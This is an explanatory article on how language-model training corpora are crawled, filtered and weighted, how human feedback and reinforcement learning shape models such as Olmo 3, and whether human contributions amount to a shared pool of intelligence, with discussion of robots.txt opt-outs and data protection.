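# How AI training data is assembled, weighted and filtered, how human feedback shapes models, and whether human contributions form a shared pool of intelligence

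## How people's writing and people's judgements enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, or the first half of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn from text that people have already written, which companies and research institutes gather in enormous quantities, and from people's judgements of a model's answers, which steer how it replies. Whether the result is a shared pool of human intelligence depends on what developers gather, what they discard, how much weight they give each piece, and who gets something in return.

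### Predicting the next token

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The body of text on which a developer trains the model is its corpus. For most of training the model has a single task, to predict each token of the corpus from the tokens before it. The training software compares the prediction with the token that the author actually wrote and computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gave that token a high probability. For a corpus of N tokens the loss is an average:

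L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose an author wrote "the kettle has boiled, so I'll make the tea". A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51 on that token (with natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make it up) to lower the loss.

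Because the loss is a plain average, text that appears more often pulls harder. Write c(s) for the number of times a passage s occurs and ℓ(s) for the loss summed over its tokens, and the formula becomes

L = (1/N) Σ c(s) ℓ(s)

so a passage that occurs ten times pulls on the parameters ten times as hard as a passage that occurs once. Strictly, this holds at a given moment of training and for copies in similar surroundings. Once the model predicts the passage well there is little loss left to remove, and further copies add less. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage, whether it is true or whether anyone found it useful. A developer who wants those things to count must change the corpus, or add later stages of training with a different signal.

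### The stages of training

Few developers describe their training fully enough for an outsider to follow it from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described each stage in *Olmo 3* and released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the models.

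Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, though training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion. About three quarters of the corpus is web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web, and most of the rest is academic papers and program code. Ettinger and colleagues kept ready-made questions and answers out of this stage, partly because they have an outsized effect on test scores and would have hidden the effects of everything else. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained specifically to hold a conversation.

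Midtraining uses the same loss on a smaller and more selected body of text, 100 billion tokens, or less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. Well over half of those tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote them, often from people's writing. For one source, the team had an OpenAI model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, and for another it had a different model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Midtraining raised the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Part of that rise reflects preparation for the tests, since one of the mathematics sources consists of new problems modelled on a test's practice questions. The model was then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to accustom it to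 long documents.

Everything after this point is post-training. It begins with supervised examples, each a prompt paired with a good answer, on which the model again learns to predict the text. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models that reason step by step before answering was trained on about 2.27 million of these examples. Some of the prompts come from ordinary people, including around 83,000 from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between users and a chatbot. For most of the examples, however, other models wrote both the reasoning and the answer.

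Preference training uses a pair of answers instead of a single one, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Most people mean this stage when they speak of human feedback. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes a process in which the model produces several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such judgements to train a reward model, which then scores new answers in place of the reviewers.

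Olmo 3's reasoning models had no raters at this stage. The team built 200,000 pairs of answers, each with one from a strong model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, and one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and counted the strong model's answer as better. They used pairs because further training Olmo 3 to imitate the strong model's answers made it worse, while training it on the contrast between a good answer and a poor one still improved it. The larger reasoning model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on a test of following instructions.

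The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, the program gives each attempt a reward, and the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two attempts out of eight are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero, and the Olmo 3 procedure discards the group.

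The reasoning models trained on about 105,000 such prompts. For mathematics, the checker compares the result with a reference answer; for code, it runs tests; and for instructions, it verifies each stated constraint. About a fifth of the prompts are general conversation, which no program can mark, so another language model scores the responses between 0 and 1. People still contribute indirectly. They wrote many of the problems, and one source consists of college-level examination questions with answers that experts wrote for students and that are now used to mark the model.

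### How developers test a choice of data

Developers make choices about data at each of these stages and settle most of them by experiment. They measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 43 tasks to test their base models and held back four other benchmarks until the models were finished, to guard against tuning the data to the tests.

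Training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost $2.75 million by the team's estimate. Instead of repeating such a run for every option, developers train small proxy models solely to predict how a choice of data will affect a large model. To set the proportions of its corpus, the Olmo 3 team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend, and fitted a statistical model to predict the results of blends it had not tried. Models this small do no better than chance on hard questions, so counting their right answers does not show which blend is better. The team instead measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the correct answer, which improves smoothly long before the model can produce that answer.

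An ablation experiment compares training runs that differ in one ingredient. In the Olmo 3 version, one model trains on 5 billion tokens of a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and another trains on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The questions made from Reddit comments passed this test, adding 3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

A gain in a small model may shrink or vanish in a large one, and the Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before moving it to 32 billion. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* that such methods fix the proportions before training starts and cannot adapt as the model learns. A more basic limitation is that "better data" here means data that raise the scores a developer has chosen to track. When Ettinger and colleagues switched to benchmarks that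 favoured coding, mathematics or general questions, the procedure produced a different blend each time. Their own emphasis on science and technology came with slightly lower scores on tests of general knowledge.

### Writers and raters

The writers are by far the larger group, though nobody knows how many there are. Developers count documents rather than people, and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus draws on about 3.9 billion documents. The writers wrote for other readers, often years earlier, to answer a stranger's question or publish a result. Most had no dealings with the developer and received no money from it.

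Raters know that their work is used to train models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preference judgements, two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, hired the annotators and obtained their consent to use the work in training. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and regional cost of living. Both vendors also took steps to stop annotators from using language models to do the job.

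Some contributors fit neither description. A person who types a request into a chatbot wants an answer, but the request may later become a training prompt, as WildChat users' requests did. Developers also make judgements. The Olmo 3 team used human annotators to work out which kinds of document were too private to keep, and chose between candidate versions of its models partly by asking them questions and reading the replies. Human judgement therefore enters at many points besides the rating of answers, usually from far fewer people than the writing does.

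### What outsiders can check

Olmo 3, Stanford's Marin and Apertus are among the few fully open models. A larger group, including the Qwen models, is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters but not the training corpus. For most leading commercial models, the developer publishes neither.

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The fall does not necessarily mean that every company became more secretive, because the list of companies changes between editions. Only six appear in all three, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But some companies clearly did become more secretive. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model,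 according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

Legislators have begun to require more disclosure. Since 1 January 2026 a California statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) judged the early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic to be broad descriptions that stop well short of naming datasets. The statute sets no specific penalty, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*, and the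 developer xAI has sued to overturn it. Developers publish separate documents under European rules, including OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and, in September, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its current flagship. Summaries of types and quantities are useful, but nobody can use them to count the duplicates in a corpus or rerun a filter.

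Published information about raters has also become less detailed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, contrasts Anthropic's 2022 research with its later documents. The 2022 research reported that the raters lived in the United States, that 68 percent were White, that about four in five were 45 or younger, and that more than 70 percent had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company states only that it works with several data work platforms, and lists the tasks their workers do.

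Even Olmo 3 is not fully transparent, because its preference pairs and many of its worked answers come from Qwen models, whose training data is private. Someone tracing one of Olmo 3's behaviours to its source may therefore get no further than text that a Qwen model generated.

Experiments on open models are fair evidence about which choices matter in commercial models and the direction of their effects. The arithmetic of the loss applies to any model that learns by predicting tokens, and Liang and colleagues treat removing duplicates, filtering for quality and mixing sources as ordinary steps across the field. Olmo 3's best reasoning model is also capable, scoring 78.1 on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition, against 70.9 for a Qwen model of the same size, though it trailed that model by about ten points on a set of difficult science questions. Open experiments are much weaker evidence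 about amounts, such as the share of a commercial corpus that comes from the web, the point at which repetition stops helping, or the number of raters. Olmo 3's use of machine-made preference pairs also does not show that large companies have stopped paying people for their opinions. Anthropic still describes human reviewers in its training notice, and OpenAI still lists human trainers among its sources.

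## What it would mean for human contributions to form a shared pool of intelligence

Several writers have concluded that a language model amounts to a common store of what a great many people know. This idea has at least four versions, drawing on the study of culture, the mathematics of majority votes, the theory of commons, and arguments about labour and property. The versions differ on what people pool, so a training practice can satisfy one but not another.

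### A store built by many minds

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her collaborators have stated this idea most fully. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, class language models as a cultural technology, a tool for passing on what other people have learned, like writing, print, libraries and internet search. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual and ask how intelligent it is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, add a comparison with markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a buyer can act on it without understanding how anyone made the goods. The summary is lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the full detail from it. Farrell and colleagues hold that a model summarises text in the same sense, while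 also letting people rearrange what it summarises. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

At a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik compared these systems to stone soup. In the folk tale, travellers claim that they can make soup from stones, and villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken that actually make it. She added that the soup is richer because the villagers pooled their food. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model stores what people wrote, since a library also stores books without improving on any of them.

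Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language itself pools human contributions. Very few people could invent number words, but almost anyone who grows up with them learns them easily, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities. A vocabulary therefore holds thousands of distinctions that earlier speakers worked out. Lupyan and colleagues also argue that a powerful enough system that learns to predict text picks up these distinctions, along with much of the structure of the world the text describes, including causal links.

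Yiu and colleagues are more doubtful about that last step. They distinguish faithfully transmitting what others believe from searching for truth, which requires contact with the world. One of their experiments posed problems in which the usual tool was missing. To hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, a participant could choose a coffee lid (which goes with coffee but does not help), a plant pot (which does help) or an irrelevant succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time and adults about 96 percent, while the language models did much worse and chose objects like the lid. Those models were of the GPT-3.5 generation, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them. Gopnik has since said that she would revise her view for a system that explored the world by itself and changed its beliefs as a result.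 Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check already supplies a narrow form of such correction, because the test outcomes do not come from the training text.

Another question is what the shared pool contains. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, uses the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with them, and intellect, which a community keeps. Intellect includes signs, conventions, habits of discipline and ready-made chains of reasoning. Devising the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks that models offer stored intellect and no creative intelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* uses a borrowed phrase, "anthology intelligence", for what human beings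 become when markets, bureaucracies and democracy let them use accumulated knowledge together. In this usage, the intelligence belongs to the people who coordinate, and the technology is only their means of coordinating.

Strictly speaking, then, the culture version supports a shared pool of intellect. Calling it a pool of intelligence requires evidence that combining contributions produces something better than the contributions themselves.

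### The wisdom of crowds

The best-known argument that combining can do this is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, set out in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the members' judgements are independent, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For an odd number of members n it is

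P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Take p = 0.6. With three members, all are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 members the figure is about 75 percent, and with 101 it is about 98 percent. Nobody in the group has become any wiser.

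This result depends mainly on voters judging independently, which is hard to achieve. Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, language, concepts and methods among the common causes that make judgements correlated. People who write for the web share all of these, and they also read and copy one another.

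A little copying is enough to cancel the benefit of numbers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, report a version of the theorem with an opinion leader, whom each voter follows with probability q. Otherwise the voter relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − q)p, and a very large crowd corrects the leader only if that product is above one half. This gives the limit

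q < 1 − 1/(2p)

which at p = 0.6 is one in six. If one voter in five follows the leader, the product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a crowd of millions goes wrong almost every time the leader does. It is then no more reliable than the leader alone. An article that hundreds of websites paraphrase can play the leader's part in a corpus.

The other premise is competence. If p is below one half, perhaps because the available evidence is misleading, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that almost no real group becomes infallible by growing. Equal votes are not always best. If one person is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right only 79 percent of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert. In general, the most accurate rule gives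 each voter a weight that depends on competence. Some questions, especially questions of value, may have no correct answer, in which case the theorem does not apply. Whether a rater should prefer a warmer tone is plausibly one of these questions.

As Shalizi points out, the training loss in pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text in the corpus. This differs from taking a majority vote, so the theorem applies differently. Suppose 60 percent of the texts that answer a yes-or-no question answer it correctly. The loss on those answers is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, whether there are ten texts or ten million. The model is then right 60 percent of the time, like a single writer, if it draws its reply at random according to its probabilities, and right every time, like the majority, if it always gives its most probable answer. This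 is a simplification, since a real model also learns from related text and from later stages of training, but it means that a large number of contributors does not by itself make the answers more accurate.

### A commons, or work that someone should pay for

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, most famously in *Governing the Commons* (1990). It is difficult to keep people out of such resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. Ostrom found that users often avoid ruining the resource by agreeing on limits, monitoring one another and penalising rule-breakers. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom extended the analysis to knowledge in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). Using knowledge mostly does not deplete it, so an encyclopedia article is still available after a thousand developers have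 trained models on it.

Using existing text does not deplete it, but heavy use of an open site can exhaust its server capacity and people's willingness to keep writing and correcting it. Contributions to some open sites have fallen.

A commons in Ostrom's sense also has rules and people who keep them. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) distinguish two ways a training data set can relate to a commons. It may come from a digital commons such as Wikipedia, or its managers may run the data set itself as a commons, even when some of the underlying material is not open. A company that copies Wikipedia into a secret corpus does only the first. Tarkowski and Warso ask for documentation, respect for contributors' choices, community involvement and ways of returning value to the commons. They stop short of asking for complete openness because material that is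 free to everyone may mostly benefit those with the money and computers to exploit it, a problem they call the paradox of open. One of their examples is UK Biobank, which controls who may use its medical data.

Others start from what contributors are owed. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl, an economist, argued in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018) that companies should pay people for the data they supply, and proposed organisations that would bargain for contributors much as trade unions do. One can read this as a claim about labour or about property, and the two cover different people. A claim based on labour covers raters and even Wikipedia editors who have let anyone reuse their text, while one based on property covers the heirs of a dead novelist, who did none of the work.

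Both claims are hard to reconcile with a commons. A knowledge commons aims to keep access wide, while a market in contributions needs some way to exclude people who will not pay. Farrell and colleagues describe a related conflict that comes with every new cultural technology, between the producers and distributors of information, who depend on each other. Distributors gain when they can get information cheaply from producers, and producers gain when distribution is cheap.

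### Five conditions

Each version leaves out something essential to another. For example, the jury theorem does not address payment, and the theory of commons does not explain why a combined answer should be correct. To test actual training practices against the shared-pool idea, this reference breaks the idea into five conditions of its own. Each condition can be met to varying degrees, and each faces a serious objection.

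- Source: the model's ability comes from what people contributed. Lupyan and colleagues put it down to "the cognitive labor of countless human minds", but a model that practises on problems marked by a program may arrive at solutions that no person ever wrote down.
- Breadth: the contributions come from people at large. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives*, warn that models predominantly reflect the norms and social structures of the dominant cultures in their training data.
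- Weight: each contribution counts on terms that the developer could defend to the person who made it. A statistical model buys good average performance with worse performance in rare situations, as the Knight First Amendment Institute paper notes, so small groups lose out even if nobody intends it.
- Combination: the whole keeps or improves on what individuals know. Models often give a narrower range of answers than a human population would, according to Sucholutsky and colleagues, and what only a few people know may disappear.
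- Return: contributors can draw on the result, and the supply of contributions lasts. The owners of the models may keep most of the gain, and Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who rely on models for correct answers will understand less themselves, which would leave them with less to contribute.

Three invented cases show why the conditions have to be separate. The first is a corpus that consists entirely of one prolific author's works. The source condition holds, since a person wrote all of it. Breadth seems to fail, though one could use Lupyan and colleagues' argument to reply that the author's vocabulary is itself the work of many generations. But then any text by anyone would count as a broad pool, so breadth has to refer to the people whose writing is in the corpus. More writing by the same author doesn't make up for the missing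 people, because ten thousand essays by one person share that person's errors, and for the jury theorem they are closer to one vote than to ten thousand. The case is harder if the author is an encyclopedist who reports what thousands of others discovered, because the knowledge in the corpus is then broad, but one person has decided what to include and whom to believe.

Suppose that a million people appear in the corpus, but their writing makes up 1 percent of the tokens the model reads and a single publisher's makes up the other 99 percent. The loss is then 0.99 times the publisher's average loss plus 0.01 times everyone else's, so a small reduction in the publisher's average loss lowers the total as much as a reduction 99 times larger in everyone else's. Despite the long list of contributors, their effective number is 1.02 by a common measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of the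 squared shares.

Unequal weight can be justified. On a question about doses, a developer could defend giving a pharmacology handbook far more weight than forum posts, for the same reason that the group of three should listen to its expert. The same defence would not work for political opinions. Weights can also favour one party while looking technical, as the Knight First Amendment Institute paper illustrates with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of the grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to reach a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated, but the unfairness was so hard to explain that they struggled to organise against it.

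The last case is an averaged answer that nobody holds. Suppose half of the historians who have studied an undated letter place it in 1590 and half in 1610, and a model gives the date as 1600. All the historians have contributed equally, but the answer contradicts every one of them and discards the evidence on both sides. Averaging can work better when people guess the weight of an ox. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the mean may be more accurate than nearly every guess, even if nobody guessed that number. Prediction alone would not normally produce the answer 1600, because a model that matches its corpus gives each of the two dates about half the probability. A blend is more likely when later training rewards answers that most raters will accept.

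*A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) calls the compressed experience in a model's output "collective empiricism", and stresses that no group need have formed a shared understanding of it or taken responsibility for it. People can sometimes reach such an understanding afterwards. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe an experiment that drew on a pool of more than 5,000 people. A language model summarised participants' statements on contested issues such as immigration, and the participants then ranked and criticised the summaries until they agreed on one. The final statement may express a view that nobody held at the start but, unlike with the historians' 1600, the people whose views went into it had a chance to reject it.

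## Collection: whose writing gets into the corpus

Most of what people write never reaches a corpus because it stays in letters, messaging apps and office drives, or on web pages that no crawler visits. Whether contributions come from people at large therefore depends on how developers collect text, which they do mostly by crawling the web.

### How a crawl works

A crawler is a program that automatically downloads web pages, starting from a list of known addresses called seeds. Before downloading anything from a site, a compliant crawler reads the site's robots.txt, a plain text file in which the owner lists what particular crawlers may and may not visit. In one example from Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, the owner asks all crawlers to skip a folder named "archives". The crawler then downloads the permitted pages and adds any new links it finds in them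 to its list.

The list grows faster than any crawler can work through it, so somebody has to decide which addresses come first. Common Crawl gives priority to domains with a high harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain x:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum covers every other domain y from which a reader could reach x by following links, and d(y, x) is the fewest links needed. A domain that 100 others link to directly, and that a further 1,000 can reach in two links, scores 100 + 500 = 600. An allotment society's website whose only incoming link is from a gardening club that nobody links to would score 1. Stefan Baack (2024), who interviewed Common Crawl's staff for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, warned that scoring domains this way makes the archive less likely to include communities with little presence online.

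Much of a downloaded web page is menus, adverts and code, so an extraction program tries to keep only the main text. Hugging Face, the company that built the open web corpus FineWeb, found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus, and that models trained on text from a different extractor did better. A program designed for articles may also treat a thread of short replies as clutter and discard what people wrote there, and it will usually miss words inside images.

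Next, a classifier estimates the language of each page. For C4, a corpus built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, Google researchers kept only pages that the classifier gave at least a 0.99 probability of being in English. FineWeb's threshold is 0.65. If both classifiers gave 0.7 to a recipe page that switches between Hindi and English, FineWeb would keep the page and C4 would drop it. Both would drop a page written entirely in Hindi. According to Common Crawl's statistics, a little under half of the pages in recent crawls are in English, so an English-only filter removes more than half of the pages before any quality filtering.

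### Other ways in

The large companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI introduced one called GPTBot in 2023 and said the crawler filtered out sources behind paywalls and sources known to gather personal information, according to The Verge's *Now you can block OpenAI’s web crawler*. Blocking GPTBot did not remove pages that OpenAI had already collected.

Program code mostly comes from public archives such as GitHub, and academic papers from PDFs, which developers convert to text with character-recognition software. Some publishers license their archives. In June 2025, a US federal judge found in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic later settled, that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. Developers also train on conversations with chatbots. Olmo 3's training data, for example, includes prompts from WildChat.

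Companies' internal records are a newer source of training data. Start-ups that are closing down have sold their email, Slack message archives and records of tasks and faults to AI developers, according to Mondaq. In August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal business data with a $10 million bid. The flight attendants' union objected, as did a software vendor that claims to own some of the data. The people who wrote these messages meant them for colleagues, and the sellers may not have asked for their consent.

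### Who is in the corpus

Few audits have tried to find out where the writers of a corpus live. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers behind a sample of C4's pages and found about 51 percent in the United States. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, or under 2 percent of the corpus. Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a writer in Lagos may well publish on an American server. But C4 contained only pages in English, so language cannot explain why Indian and Nigerian pages were so scarce.

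The largest site in C4 was Google's patent archive, ahead of Wikipedia. Some of the archive's text was machine-translated from other countries' patents, so a corpus that appears to be in English may include the work of people who wrote in Japanese or Chinese.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets covering 608 languages. The number of languages and countries represented had risen sharply since 2013, but by relative measures their representation had not significantly improved. Developers have some control over this balance. The Swiss team behind Apertus trained the model on text in more than 1,800 languages and gave about 40 percent of the pretraining data to languages other than English. For many small languages, however, Bible translations and Wikipedia articles make up much of what a crawler can find,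 and neither is a good record of how speakers of those languages think or talk.

### Refusing

Site owners are increasingly blocking AI crawlers. BuzzStream, a public relations platform, studied almost 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79 percent blocked at least one training crawler (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites*). Two years earlier, 61 out of 106 sites blocked at least one AI crawler of any kind. According to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*, 75 percent of the sites BuzzStream studied blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 62 percent blocked GPTBot. Blocking Common Crawl most affects the open corpora that depend on it.

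Other counts are much lower. An Axios analysis of 102 major American publishers, cited by Digital Trends, found that 42 percent blocked AI training crawlers. The samples differ, and BuzzStream's figure includes any site that blocks at least one of six crawlers. Outside the news business, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that nearly 40 percent of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, though Zyte sells scraping tools. Reuters and Time have gone further than blocking named crawlers and now refuse all AI crawlers except those on an approved list, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

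A crawler can ignore robots.txt. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for managing bots, calculated that 30 percent of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 did so, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. That figure includes bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, among them the worst offender TollBit named, so it does not measure how often training crawlers ignore robots.txt.

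Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reports that the measurement firm ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of four large AI companies, and that only 0.15 percent of them were for robots.txt. This low share doesn't show whether the crawlers obeyed the file, because a crawler does not need to reread it before every page. The percentage amounts to 1.5 million requests across a little over 50 publisher sites, or an average of up to 1,000 per site per day.

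Refusals can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. More than 340 American local news sites now limit access by the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine preserves old web pages, because they fear AI companies will take their articles from it. No publisher has confirmed this has happened, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). Historians and reporters may lose a record of places that few other outlets cover.

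### The AI-training token

Robots.txt was designed to control crawling. In a video covered in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026), Gary Illyes of Google explains that the file has no standard way to express what a company may do with a page after downloading it. Site owners who want their pages to appear in search results but not in a training corpus have had to write a separate rule for each company.

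On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal for a single rule to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The rule puts a "policy token" where the name of a crawler would normally go. In the proposal's own example, a site refuses training on everything except its press kit:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
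Allow: /press-kit/
```

Training here means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model, as defined in a separate IETF working-group draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). The definition excludes models that only classify or rank. The token does not stop anyone from crawling, and a general rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as a refusal of training. A site with no rule using the token has expressed no preference, which was true of every site at the time of the proposal, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Private licences can override the preference (MediaNews, *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI*, 2026).

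Anthropic has begun to implement the token. OpenAI expects to honour it within months, Microsoft from 1 February 2027 and Google sometime in 2027. Meta has praised the idea but has not committed to it. Google plans to treat the token as a block on Google-Extended, an existing control that covers both training and grounding, which means supplying a model with web pages while it answers a question. A publisher that wants only to refuse training could therefore also disappear from some answers given by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Microsoft lets publishers decide about training and grounding separately.

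Publishers object to the token's default more than to its wording. SPUR is a coalition of more than 80 publishers, according to Press Gazette's *Daily Mail joins coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*. Its technical lead, Alex Springer, told Digiday that the token normalises the view that content is available for training unless the owner says otherwise. He also complained that the companies had announced support for an unreviewed draft. The draft is still one person's work, without IETF endorsement, and expires on 3 May 2027 unless renewed. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, also criticises the announcements for leaving out important context about the standards process and the policy debate.

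Paul Bannister of Raptive, a media company, called the token useless because none of the companies had promised to stop buying data from scrapers that ignore it, or to stop using Common Crawl. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the token also doesn't affect text the companies have already collected. I think Bannister's objection about other suppliers is the most serious, because a company could keep its promise and still train on a page it got from someone else. The token may still have some value, since a developer can apply refusals to text it already holds. The Apertus team did this by removing pages from sites that had since blocked AI crawlers.

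### People who appear in the text

Only a site's owner can edit its robots.txt, so people the site describes have to rely on data protection law. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation. The draft covers private organisations that scrape personal data to train generative models, or that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped.

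Such organisations often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis. They must have a legitimate interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB suggests measures that would help, including leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping. A newspaper that refuses scraping for purely commercial reasons could therefore also protect the people in its articles. Developers should normally inform the people whose data they collect, but they may not have to contact each one if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Since developers collect billions of pages, they will probably never contact most of these people.

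### Public, permitted and contributed

People arguing about consent often confuse three properties of a text. A text is public if anyone can read it without a password or payment. It is permitted if someone entitled to decide has allowed its use for training, through a licence, a contract or a general permission in law. It is contributed if the writer supplied it knowing that it would train a model. A Wikipedia article is public and its licence permits reuse, but most of its editors wrote for readers. The emails of a bankrupt company might be permitted without being public or contributed. A rater's judgement is contributed but may never become public.

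Developers can build a corpus mostly from permitted text. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) assembled 211.1 billion tokens this way. From existing web collections, they took pages on government sites, pages on sites known to use an open licence, and pages that contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" (an open licence) but no phrase such as "all rights reserved". They added scientific papers, patents, code and a large amount of text written by other models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from this corpus, had a higher average score on ten tests than models trained on other openly licensed collections. It came close to models trained on ordinary web corpora, but the best of those scored higher.

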